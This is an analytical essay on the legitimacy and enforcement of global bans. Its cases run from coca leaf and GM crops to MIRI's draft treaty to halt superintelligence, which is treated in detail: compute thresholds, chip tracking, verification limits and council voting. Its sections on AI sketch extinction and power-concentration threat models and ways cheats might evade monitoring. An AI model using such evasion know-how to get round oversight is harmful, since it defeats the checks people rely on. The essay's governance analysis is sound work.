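People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years. Jelsma (2026) writes in *The World Health Organization coca review* that the leaves contain 0.2% to 0.8% cocaine and that chewing them has a mild effect comparable to that of coffee. The 1961 convention nevertheless put the leaf in the same category as cocaine and required countries to abolish coca chewing within 25 years.

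Bolivia asked in 2009 to remove the requirement, but several governments, including the United States, objected. Bolivia then left the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation that allowed traditional uses within the country. Fifteen countries objected, far fewer than the third of all members needed to keep Bolivia out. So a determined state could get an exception to the global rule, but only by leaving the convention first.

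In 2023 Bolivia requested a WHO review of the coca leaf's status, and Colombia later supported it. WHO's experts found that traditional coca chewing and tea did not appear to pose significant health risks. They still recommended keeping the leaf in the strictest category, because it is easy and profitable to make cocaine from it and the cocaine market is growing. In March 2026 the UN commission kept coca in that category (WHO (2026)). The advocacy group WOLA explains that the commission didn't vote because only proposals to change a drug's status go to a vote.

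In *Coca Chronicles*, Jelsma and Walsh object that the committee excluded anyone from the Andes or with previous expertise on coca. They also argue that the treaty's separate controls on growing coca would remain even if the leaf came off the list. By their rough calculation, a trafficker would need about 700,000 tea bags, costing almost $90,000, to extract a kilogram of cocaine that sells wholesale in Europe for about $20,000. The calculation is convincing for tea bags but less so for sacks of leaves, which a legal export trade might also need.

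WHO's worry about supply is reasonable. *Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand* (Vicent Fernández, 2026) reports that Bolivia's coca crop reached a record in 2025 and that the gap between the crop and legal demand widened. But the crop grew while the leaf was already in the strictest category, so that category seems to have done little to control supply.

The burden of the international ban on coca leaf falls mainly on people who have a use for the leaf, while countries where nobody chews coca give up almost nothing. Bolivia's exemption doesn't protect Andean migrants in Europe, who can face prosecution for bringing coca products home. Marijuana Moment reports that researchers often can't obtain the leaves to study.

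### Whether drug use would be higher without control

Drug use might have risen much more without prohibition, so the rise doesn't show that prohibition has no effect. More than two billion people drink alcohol and over a billion use tobacco, both of which are legal in most countries. The world produced about 41,000 tons of opium in 1906–07, when its population was less than a quarter of today's. Illegal production peaked in 2017 at about a quarter of that amount.

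Control probably also reduces use by raising prices. If legal cocaine cost a tenth as much as illegal cocaine and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, people would consume about 3.2 times as much (10^0.5). This estimate is rough because nobody has observed such a large price change. A government could also tax a legal drug to keep it expensive.

American alcohol prohibition gives more direct evidence. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60% or 70%. Prohibition probably did reduce drinking, but by much less once the black market had developed.

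Critics such as the International Drug Policy Consortium (*Documenting failure, avoiding solutions*, 2026) see the growing markets as evidence that drug control has failed. Drug control has not eliminated drugs, but it may keep use well below what it would be in a free market. Its harms include millions of arrests and large criminal incomes. Whether it is worth the harms and expense depends on how harmful the extra drug use would be, and on whether regulation or treatment could prevent much of that use with less harm and expense. Only one in 12 people with a drug use disorder is in treatment.

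### When the customers are governments

Drug control is a poor guide to bans on technologies that only a few large plants can produce, because inspectors can watch those plants for a tiny fraction of what it costs to police hundreds of millions of drug users. Government buyers are also easier to identify, and they have alliances and trade to lose.

But governments can be even less sensitive to price than drug users. A government that thinks its survival depends on a weapon will pay almost anything for it. With a price elasticity of 0.1, doubling the price would reduce purchases by only 7% and raise sellers' revenue by 87%. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network made a lot of money from a few customers. Police also can't arrest a government, so enforcement may require sanctions or war, which cost far more than inspectors.

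As a technology gets smaller and cheaper, the drug trade becomes a better guide to the cost of enforcing a ban on it. Enforcers might have to search ordinary laboratories, homes and computers. They would then need to spend more to maintain the same level of control, and more of the burden would fall on people who had no part in agreeing to the ban. This danger also affects the likely cost of halting AI.

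Those people would probably have less bargaining power than the owners of a few large plants. China and India could refuse to join the ozone treaty until rich countries offered to help pay. Farmers in Helmand had no such choice and received little help when they lost their main source of income.

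## Can unequal societies with different values accept one authority?

The Taliban imposed their poppy ban without asking farmers to agree. A world authority that claimed a right to rule would need to justify that claim with more than force, but it couldn't get everyone's agreement. Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for global institutions that requires more than governments' consent but less than a world democracy.

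### More than signatures, less than a world parliament

Abusive governments have no legitimacy to pass on to an international institution, but requiring every state's consent might still protect weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection isn't worth letting any tyranny veto a valuable institution. They add that weak states are a majority in multilateral bodies and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies than inside them.

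The consent of democracies counts for more but still isn't sufficient. Voters choose a government, which appoints delegates, who supervise international officials, so voters have very little control over those officials. Democracies also answer to their own citizens and may ignore foreigners, who are often poorer. A world parliament would solve this in theory, but many of the states that would have to form it are undemocratic, and people disagree about whether they want a global government.

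Buchanan and Keohane's own standard has five main conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continuing consent | Democracies that respect their citizens' rights keep supporting the institution, though not every one of them has to |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution doesn't persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence |
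| Comparative benefit | It provides something people couldn't get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better |
| Institutional integrity | It follows its own procedures and pursues its declared goals |
| Openness | Outsiders can get information, demand reasons, and challenge both the goals and the choice of people to whom officials answer |

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme illustrates a failure of integrity. It let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to buy food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and UN bodies allegedly ignored their own rules for preventing this.

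Openness matters partly because outsiders can rarely check the other conditions directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer doesn't know what is wrong, but has good reason to suspect a problem. An institution also has to be open to the people it affects. The World Bank was long very accountable to its largest donors, but that accountability did little for people in the countries where it lent.

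An institution can meet this standard without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it. It also doesn't have to meet every condition completely. An institution that broke its own rules might still be legitimate if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse. This flexibility is sensible, but an authority that claimed to be preventing a catastrophe could easily abuse it.

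### Objections to the standard

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, asks who is supposed to benefit. A body that prevented irregular migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants. "Comparative benefit" can't be assessed until someone decides whose gains and losses count. The consent condition also doesn't specify whether India's consent should count for more than Iceland's, or what happens when democracies disagree.

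Karlsson Schaffer also thinks the standard treats political conflict as if it were ignorance. Openness helps when people lack information, but two people with the same information may still want different things. This is a strong objection to any hope that debate will produce agreement, but a weaker one to openness itself, since people who disagree still need to know what an authority is doing.

Buchanan later noted, according to deGuzman and Kelly in *The International Criminal Court Is Legitimate Enough to Deserve Support*, that no theory specifies how much weight each condition deserves, how high a score is enough, or where an institution ends and the system around it begins. For example, the International Criminal Court has no general power over the United States, China and Russia, which never joined, and Buchanan wondered whether to blame the court or the treaty system for this. DeGuzman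 and Kelly reply that the court can't make countries join, and that punishing some war criminals is better than punishing none.

That reply works less well for a ban on a dangerous technology. Convicting one war criminal does some good even if another goes free, but a ban that exempted the most powerful states might exempt the states most able to build the technology.

Another objection is that one standard of legitimacy can't suit both a body that allocates radio frequencies and one that can close laboratories. In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, the philosopher Antoinette Scherz argues that the requirements for legitimacy should rise with an institution's power. This power depends on how many issues the institution's rules cover, how important those issues are to people's lives, whether the rules bind people directly or only through governments, and how large the rules' effects are.

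| Power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them | Democratic states consent | None |
| Medium | Make sure its rules don't undermine them | People can contest its decisions | A right to take part in deliberation |
| High | Protect them from others | Democratic states are represented | Both individuals and states take part |

An authority that suppressed one technology would cover a narrow field, but its decisions could affect people's health, work and safety. If governments carried out its rules, it would have medium power on this scale. If it could close a laboratory by its own order, it would have high power. The people it ruled would then need a direct part in its decisions, which no existing arms control body offers.

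### An authority that only forbids

An authority that only forbids can't show the disasters it has averted, so it will have trouble demonstrating any comparative benefit. It could make its case easier to test by publishing its risk estimates in advance, recording near misses, and stating what evidence would lead it to lift the ban.

But publishing the authority's reasons might help someone build the forbidden technology. Buchanan and Keohane want a very strong presumption in favour of openness, but they accept exceptions. As a compromise, the authority could let a few outside experts, including some chosen by governments that oppose the ban, see the secret evidence. Everyone else would have to trust those experts, so the authority would still be less open than the standard ideally requires.

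Even a uniform ban would cost some people a larger share of their income than others. Suppose a forbidden crop would have been worth $100 a year to each person. Someone with an income of $50,000 would lose 0.2% of it, and someone with $1,000 would lose 10%. If both faced the same danger from the crop, the poorer person could reasonably accept more risk to get it. A richer and a poorer society could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the ban.

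Some of the people whom a banned technology would have helped or harmed aren't born yet and can't consent or object, so both supporters and opponents of a ban can claim to speak for future generations. A ban leaves those generations free to change their minds, which extinction would not. But lifting a ban after 30 years does nothing for people who died waiting for a cure. Keeping the choice open is therefore a good argument for banning a technology that might kill everyone, but a much weaker one when the danger is local and people could stop using the technology later.

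In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, the philosopher Lefkowitz (2016) argues that countries have a duty to accept common rules when they can't avoid threatening one another's fundamental interests, but may choose whether to join if they can treat one another justly by keeping their activities apart. On this view, a country would have no right to stay out of a ban on an engineered virus, but it could decide for itself about a medicine that endangered only the patients who took it.

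Lefkowitz also argues that an undemocratic institution can have some legitimacy if people treat one another more justly by obeying it than by relying on their own biased judgement. An expert body might meet this test for viruses. The test would be harder to meet for a technology that divided experts, because people would have less reason to think the body's judgement was better than their own.

### Three disputes over modified crops

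Genetically modified crops are a difficult case for Lefkowitz's test because people disagree about whether the effects stay in the country that grows them. Pollen and grain cross borders, and customers' fears also spread between countries. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the modified foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Several governments and courts still restricted these crops, partly for reasons other than health.

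The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about European restrictions on genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the European Community had unduly delayed approvals between 1999 and 2003, and that nine bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe, or whether Europe could require approval before anyone sold them.

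The WTO panel also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that lets countries refuse modified organisms when the evidence about harm is uncertain, because the complaining countries weren't members. So the two sets of global rules differed on who has to prove what. Faude and Grobe Kreul (2020) argue that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on how it deals with harm it causes outside its own field, such as the effect of WTO patent rules on public health. By that measure, a trade body that rules on crops has to take some responsibility for how its rulings affect farming and the environment.

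The disagreement continued after the ruling. Canada and Argentina settled with Europe, but several European countries kept their bans. In 2015 the European Union let its members forbid cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use, and 17 countries and parts of two others soon did. The union has a common court and parliament, and its members are rich democracies, but it still had to give up a uniform rule on cultivation.

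Zambia had much more at stake in 2002, when a drought left nearly three million of its people short of food. The United States offered maize that included genetically modified grain. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, and kept refusing after Zambian scientists had visited several countries to study the evidence. The government worried about the health of people who ate maize at almost every meal. It also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and that European buyers would then reject Zambian exports. Neighbouring countries accepted the maize, though some had it milled first so that nobody could plant it.

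There was little reason to fear for health, since Americans had been eating the same maize for years, and milling would have dealt with most of the worry about planting. The fear for exports was more reasonable, because Zambia could not control European customers' attitudes. But the people who went hungry had little say. In one district, villagers overpowered a guard and took the maize. A global authority would have overruled those villagers by banning the maize, or their elected government by requiring it to accept the grain.

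In the Philippines, the dispute over Golden Rice was within one country. The rice contains a maize gene and a bacterial gene that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers expected it to supply 30% to 50% of a young child's vitamin A needs in a country where many children don't get enough. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. Farmers and campaigners led by the MASIPAG network went to court, arguing that the government hadn't properly established its safety.

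In April 2024 the Court of Appeals sided with them and revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a modified eggplant. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before scientists have settled whether something is harmful. The state bodies behind the crops contested the ruling, but it stopped farmers from planting either crop in the meantime.

A national court that could hear both sides decided the case, which gives the decision a better claim to legitimacy than most global bodies could offer. But the process left out small children with poor diets, who perhaps had the most to gain from the rice but don't bring lawsuits. Other countries could still approve the rice and produce evidence about its effects, which the same decision by a world court would have prevented.

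### What makes people accept international authority

Surveys can show what makes people believe an authority has the right to rule, but not whether it has that right. In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested whether people object to international power as such. They described different ways of making climate policy to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. In some versions, countries decided by majority vote, so a country could be outvoted, or decisions automatically took effect within each country.

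Neither change had a statistically significant average effect on how legitimate people thought the arrangement was. People understood that their country would lose control, but their views depended more on whether they expected the process to be fair and the policy to work.

For *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg showed 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans pairs of imaginary international organisations in May 2019. The organisations differed in their authority, purpose, procedures and performance. People had less confidence in those with extensive authority over their members, but information about procedures and performance had larger effects than information about authority or purpose. In the United States, extensive authority reduced confidence less among people who favoured international cooperation than among others.

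The two results may be compatible. If 1,600 people are split evenly between two descriptions, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about five percentage points, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a small effect. Asking each person to compare several pairs of organisations produces more judgements and can detect smaller differences. Most likely, people mildly dislike international authority but care more about how it behaves.

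Good procedures may not help much when people already hold strong views about the subject. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment in four countries which found that both procedure and performance mattered to people. But Stockholm University's summary of the research, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, reports that the UN's climate body was an exception. People's existing beliefs probably determined their opinion of it, so reforming it was unlikely to win over its critics. A body that banned a politically divisive technology might have the same problem.

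Politicians can also change people's minds about whether an authority is legitimate. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries, in which criticism of an organisation had more effect than praise. An authority that suppressed a technology would give politicians plenty to criticise and few visible successes to praise.

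None of these experiments dealt with a body that could forbid a technology worldwide. Polls about superintelligence show considerable support for a ban, but most don't specify who would impose it. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

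Britain and America are both rich, English-speaking countries, and opinion about AI in general differs between richer and poorer countries. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People who expect more from a technology will probably be less willing to give it up, so support for a ban in Britain and America is weak evidence that people in Nigeria or India would support one.

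People also disagree about whom they would trust as a regulator. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A council run by the United States and China might have the most power to enforce a ban but rather little public trust.

### Whether legitimacy produces compliance

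Even if people thought an authority legitimate, their governments might not obey it. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they helped to write them and because breaking promises damages their standing. They attributed most failures to ambiguous rules, a lack of money or skills, or the time needed to make changes. They recommended reporting, clearer rules and technical help rather than sanctions, which are expensive and which powerful states tend to use selectively, damaging the treaty's legitimacy.

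George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments comply so often because most treaties require so little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty needs hardly any enforcement, but states gain more by cheating on a deeper one, so the punishment has to be greater.

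A simple model can combine the two views. Let G be what a government would gain by cheating, L the value it places on obeying a rule it considers legitimate, q the chance that others catch it, and S the cost of the sanctions that would follow. The government complies if

G < L + qS

Suppose L is 6 and q is 50%. If cheating is worth 5, the government complies without any sanctions, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. If cheating is worth 50, sanctions have to cost the government more than 88 to deter it. Without a sense of legitimacy, they would have to cost more than 100, so legitimacy helps only a little with the deeper treaty.

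But legitimacy may also make the sanctions work better. Other governments are more willing to share intelligence about a breach and help punish it if they think the rule is fair. If this raised the chance of detection to 80%, sanctions of just over 55 would be enough. This indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one, because it doesn't depend on the conscience of the government that wants to cheat.

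The evidence is hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments usually followed it. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that much of the difference between these countries and others existed before they signed, because the countries that accepted the rule were already the most likely to follow it.

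Bans on technologies partly support each side. Russia missed its deadline for giving up ozone-depleting gases partly because it lacked money, and help with closing its factories worked, as Chayes and Chayes would predict. Syria hid nerve agent because it wanted to use it, so technical help would have been pointless. A ban on a technology that gave a decisive military advantage would be very deep, so Downs and colleagues are the better guide to it. Legitimacy would still matter, mainly because it would make more countries willing to help enforce the ban.

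### Votes, payments and exits

Designers of an authority can try to win states' consent by giving them a say in its decisions, paying them for what they give up, or letting them leave. Each of these makes its ban on the technology less effective in some way.

| Design | Why states might accept it | Cost in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous voting | Nobody can impose a rule on them | One state can block any decision |
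| One vote per state | Small countries have an equal voice | Large states may ignore decisions they lose |
| Votes weighted by money or power | The states that matter most will join | Weaker states have less reason to obey or help |
| A majority of both rich and poor states | Neither group can dictate to the other | Decisions are slower, and either group can block them |
| Compensation | The ban costs them less | Donors may not pay, and states may exaggerate their plans |
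| A right to leave | They aren't trapped if the authority goes wrong | A state can leave when it most wants the technology |

Unanimity becomes almost unworkable with many members. If each of the UN's 193 members were independently 99% likely to support a decision, all would agree only about 14% of the time. Simple majority voting avoids this, but the 97 smallest members could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's population. Counting votes by population would let the ten largest countries outvote everyone else.

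The ozone fund requires contested decisions to win a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones, which seems the fairest compromise for sharing out money. The same rule would be risky for an emergency decision to stop a project, because the government responsible for the project might need to persuade only half of one group to block it. An authority could use the double majority to set general rules and let a smaller, independent panel apply them, subject to appeal.

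Compensation works best when a ban has a known cost and donors have a reason to pay. Ecuador tested this in 2007, when it offered to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní rainforest untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. Foreign governments liked the idea, but by 2013 Ecuador had received only about $13 million, and the president abandoned the plan. When Ecuadorians were given a vote on the drilling in 2023, they chose to stop it and give up the oil money without compensation.

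Paying states to give up an unbuilt technology would be harder, because no one knows what it would be worth. A government might also start a programme just to be paid to stop. Sharing the benefits of safer alternatives could reduce both problems. For example, a country that gave up a dangerous line of biological research could get guaranteed access to vaccines developed elsewhere. This would cost donors less than cash compensation for a hypothetical loss, and they would have less reason to break their promise.

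Exit rights make joining less frightening, especially for a country that fears being outvoted or living under a despotic authority. They also make continuing consent more meaningful, since a member that stays when it could leave has in some sense renewed its agreement. The European opt-out on genetically modified crops kept the common approval system going by letting countries refuse part of it.

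When the banned technology is a weapon, the value of a right to leave the treaty depends heavily on the notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and a government can do much of the preparation before giving it. A notice period longer than the time needed to build the weapon would give other states time to bargain or defend themselves, provided that inspectors stayed until the end. An authority could also require a departing member to return any equipment it had received under the treaty.

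An authority that members can leave isn't fully a central authority, because its decisions bind only those who stay. That is acceptable for crops, and perhaps for weapons that other states can deter. But if a single breach could kill everyone, letting members leave freely would defeat the purpose of the ban. Societies would then have to accept rules they couldn't escape, so it would be much more important for them to have a real say in making those rules and deciding when to end them.

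## Could a global authority suppress advanced AI?

A country could leave MIRI's proposed agreement against superintelligence, but it would have to give up its AI chips, and other countries could attack it if it later tried to build the technology. Aaron Scher and three colleagues drafted the agreement to delay superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft includes numbers, voting rules and deadlines, so we can compare it in some detail with earlier bans.

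### What the agreement would forbid

An AI system acquires most of its abilities in training, when computers repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside it. Nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do, so MIRI would limit computation rather than abilities. It would set two thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

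| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one above the limit. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to retrain an old model.

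The agreement would also control hardware. Anyone whose chips have more total computing power than 16 H100s, NVIDIA chips widely used to train AI, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger groups of chips. Owners could still use them for approved work, such as running existing chatbots. Inspectors might enforce that limit by slowing the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does.

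The hardware limit matches the thresholds. With sixteen H100s, a small group could secretly reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Members would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across scattered computers, or improves AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and whistleblowers could get asylum. MIRI thinks this is manageable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

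Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If they failed, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The agreement would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Enforcers would not have to prove a developer's intentions, but a university that trained an oversized translation system would be in the same legal position as a laboratory trying to build something that could kill everyone.

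### Why limits on chips require limits on ideas

MIRI assumes, from a 2024 estimate, that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then fall below the lower threshold, and so out of the inspectors' sight, after

log(10²⁴ / 10²²) / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By then, 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what would take them two years today. Lowering the thresholds to keep up would eventually mean monitoring consumers' computers, which MIRI doubts is possible and thinks would be wrong even if it were. The ban on research is meant to prevent this by slowing the fall in the computing power needed to develop AI.

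| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time to go from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 1.2 times | 25 years |

The first dangerous system might need much more than 10²⁴ operations. If it would take 10²⁷ today and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would drop below the upper threshold in 6.3 years and the lower one in 10.5. Limits on chips alone might therefore be enough for a ten-year delay, but they would not be enough for the decades MIRI wants.

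A ban on large training runs might slow the fall in required computation somewhat even without a ban on research, because researchers could no longer test new methods on the largest systems. But progress also comes in jumps, so a single discovery could defeat even a fairly successful research ban. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. If a research ban slowed the yearly fall to a factor of 1.5, a similar discovery would bring almost five years' worth of progress at once.

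It would be hard to stop people from having ideas about how to build advanced AI. MIRI expects most researchers to obey the law, and a ban on publishing would keep them from building on one another's work. The Catholic Index had a similar effect in Italy, where talented people moved into safer subjects. But MIRI concedes that an entirely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A project that small would be even harder to find than the huge Soviet germ-weapons programme.

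AI systems can also do forbidden research themselves. When MIRI wrote the draft in 2025, it judged that existing systems were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now out of date, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. Inspectors would therefore have to check what people asked existing systems to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. MIRI says that checking use is much harder than checking training, and its draft concentrates on training. An agreement starting today would need stricter rules on use.

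### How well chips work as a chokepoint

Advanced chipmaking is about as concentrated as any industry. MIRI cites TSMC and ASML, as Miotti does in arguing for a ban. It also points out that two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and that perhaps two or three factories make most of the main processors. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory.

Finding the chips that people already own is harder. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find any site with 100,000 H100s easily, and probably any site with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The limit is 16, so to find sites that exceed it but have fewer than about 1,000 chips, the authority would depend heavily on sales records, informers and the honesty of governments.

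Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A secret project with 1% of that middle estimate, or 1,400 chips, could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over eight days if they were all H100s. But China's government had little reason to help enforce American rules. If it had joined a ban and feared superintelligence itself, smugglers would have had to deceive both governments.

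China's own factories matter for a similar reason. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. This was far fewer than NVIDIA sold, but more than enough for a forbidden project. China's factories would be one more set of sites to inspect if it joined the agreement, but if it stayed out, their production would make a ban on advanced AI almost impossible to enforce without war.

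Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. A halt that began now would therefore leave people worldwide with copies of a nearly up-to-date system. The limit on retraining would restrict large improvements to it, but small groups could still make modest ones.

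Inspectors could start with fairly simple methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each necessary tool is. Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories scored high. Chips that report their location or block forbidden work scored low, as did controls on consumer computers. An early halt would therefore require many inspectors inside data centres, and companies and armies would worry about what the inspectors might learn. The same worry arises in other cases where permitted and forbidden uses look alike.

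Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that countries could probably verify many AI agreements given enough political will, but that most of the methods needed years of research first. They worried especially about cheats who split one large training run among several data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, because inspectors would have to watch even relatively small sites.

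Chips are therefore a good chokepoint for very large projects, at least for the next few years, but a poor one for small projects. They will become less effective as a chokepoint if training keeps getting cheaper.

### The economic stakes

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about 0.6% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Some of this money is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and data centres could still run existing models after a halt. A halt would therefore waste only part of the money, but investors who expected better models would lose a great deal.

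Inspection would be cheap by comparison. Suppose the world had 20,000 sites with more than 16 H100s, and inspectors visited each one monthly. At the nuclear inspectorate's average of about €57,000 a check, this would cost about €14 billion a year, or roughly 2% of what the four companies plan to spend.

The bigger loss would be what better AI might have produced. Suppose the world economy would grow by 3% a year during a ten-year halt, but by 4% without one. The halt would cost about $80 trillion in lost output over the decade. If governments valued each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $1 million, far less than American agencies do, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify that cost.

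If AI would have raised growth to 10%, as some enthusiasts expect, the loss would be about $690 trillion, and the halt would have to lower the risk by more than eight percentage points. MIRI says many people put the total risk at around 10%, so a halt would have to remove most of it. However, AI powerful enough to triple the world's growth rate would probably be more dangerous than AI that added one percentage point.

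These figures leave out people new medicines might have saved and the future generations that extinction would prevent. They also hold only if the halt works. If it had only a one-in-five chance of lasting long enough to help, the risk it was meant to remove would have to be five times as large to justify the same losses. The case for a halt therefore depends as much on whether governments could enforce it as on how dangerous superintelligence is.

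### A council of two

The United States and China could add members to MIRI's proposed Executive Council, but both would have to agree to any positive decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI argues that no agreement could work without them, and that a smaller council can change the rules faster as technology develops.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different design and includes work by the same institute.

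| | Two-state council | Companion treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Fifteen states, usually by majority |
| Other members | May recommend changes | Have one vote each in a conference that sets policy |
| Surprise inspections | Both council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Details of declared training | Go to the United States and China | Stay confidential unless someone breaks the rules |
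| Who pays | Council members | All members |

The companion treaty would give the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats, but no vetoes. Small countries would have much more say. The United States and China could also lose votes on matters they considered vital to their security, so they would be less likely to join.

The two-state council does poorly on consent and accountability. It could amend the agreement for all members without a vote by the others. Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would have to hand over or destroy their larger groups of chips and could still be attacked, so staying is weak evidence that they still consent. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet MIRI suggests that it simply declare itself bound by the rules.

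The council's voting rules also protect its own members. The United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of their own sites, whereas blocking an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty takes a three-quarters majority. MIRI's proposal would partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and see all the information the technical body collected. That might reassure the two governments, but it wouldn't help a third country that suspected both of them.

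The council would review each military strike and could recommend sanctions if it found the strike unnecessary. But that finding would need consensus, so a council member could block a finding against its own strike. MIRI cites the attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for such strikes. But inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and an attack on a data centre might likewise persuade a government to hide its remaining chips.

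MIRI accepts that governments could abuse centralised chips and surveillance of researchers, but argues that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and suggests limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and openness.

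This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers will soon learn to control superintelligence. But MIRI itself thinks they probably won't, and in that case the main danger is extinction rather than dictatorship. The reply also compares the agreement only with an uncontrolled race. A council with more members, a limited term and an independent court might reduce the risk of tyranny further while still preventing a race.

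Two-state control would also leave today's AI in use. Armies and police could keep running it, and sensitive military sites might get less intrusive inspections. Governments that already use AI to watch their citizens would therefore keep that power, and everyone else would lose the chance to build a better system.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

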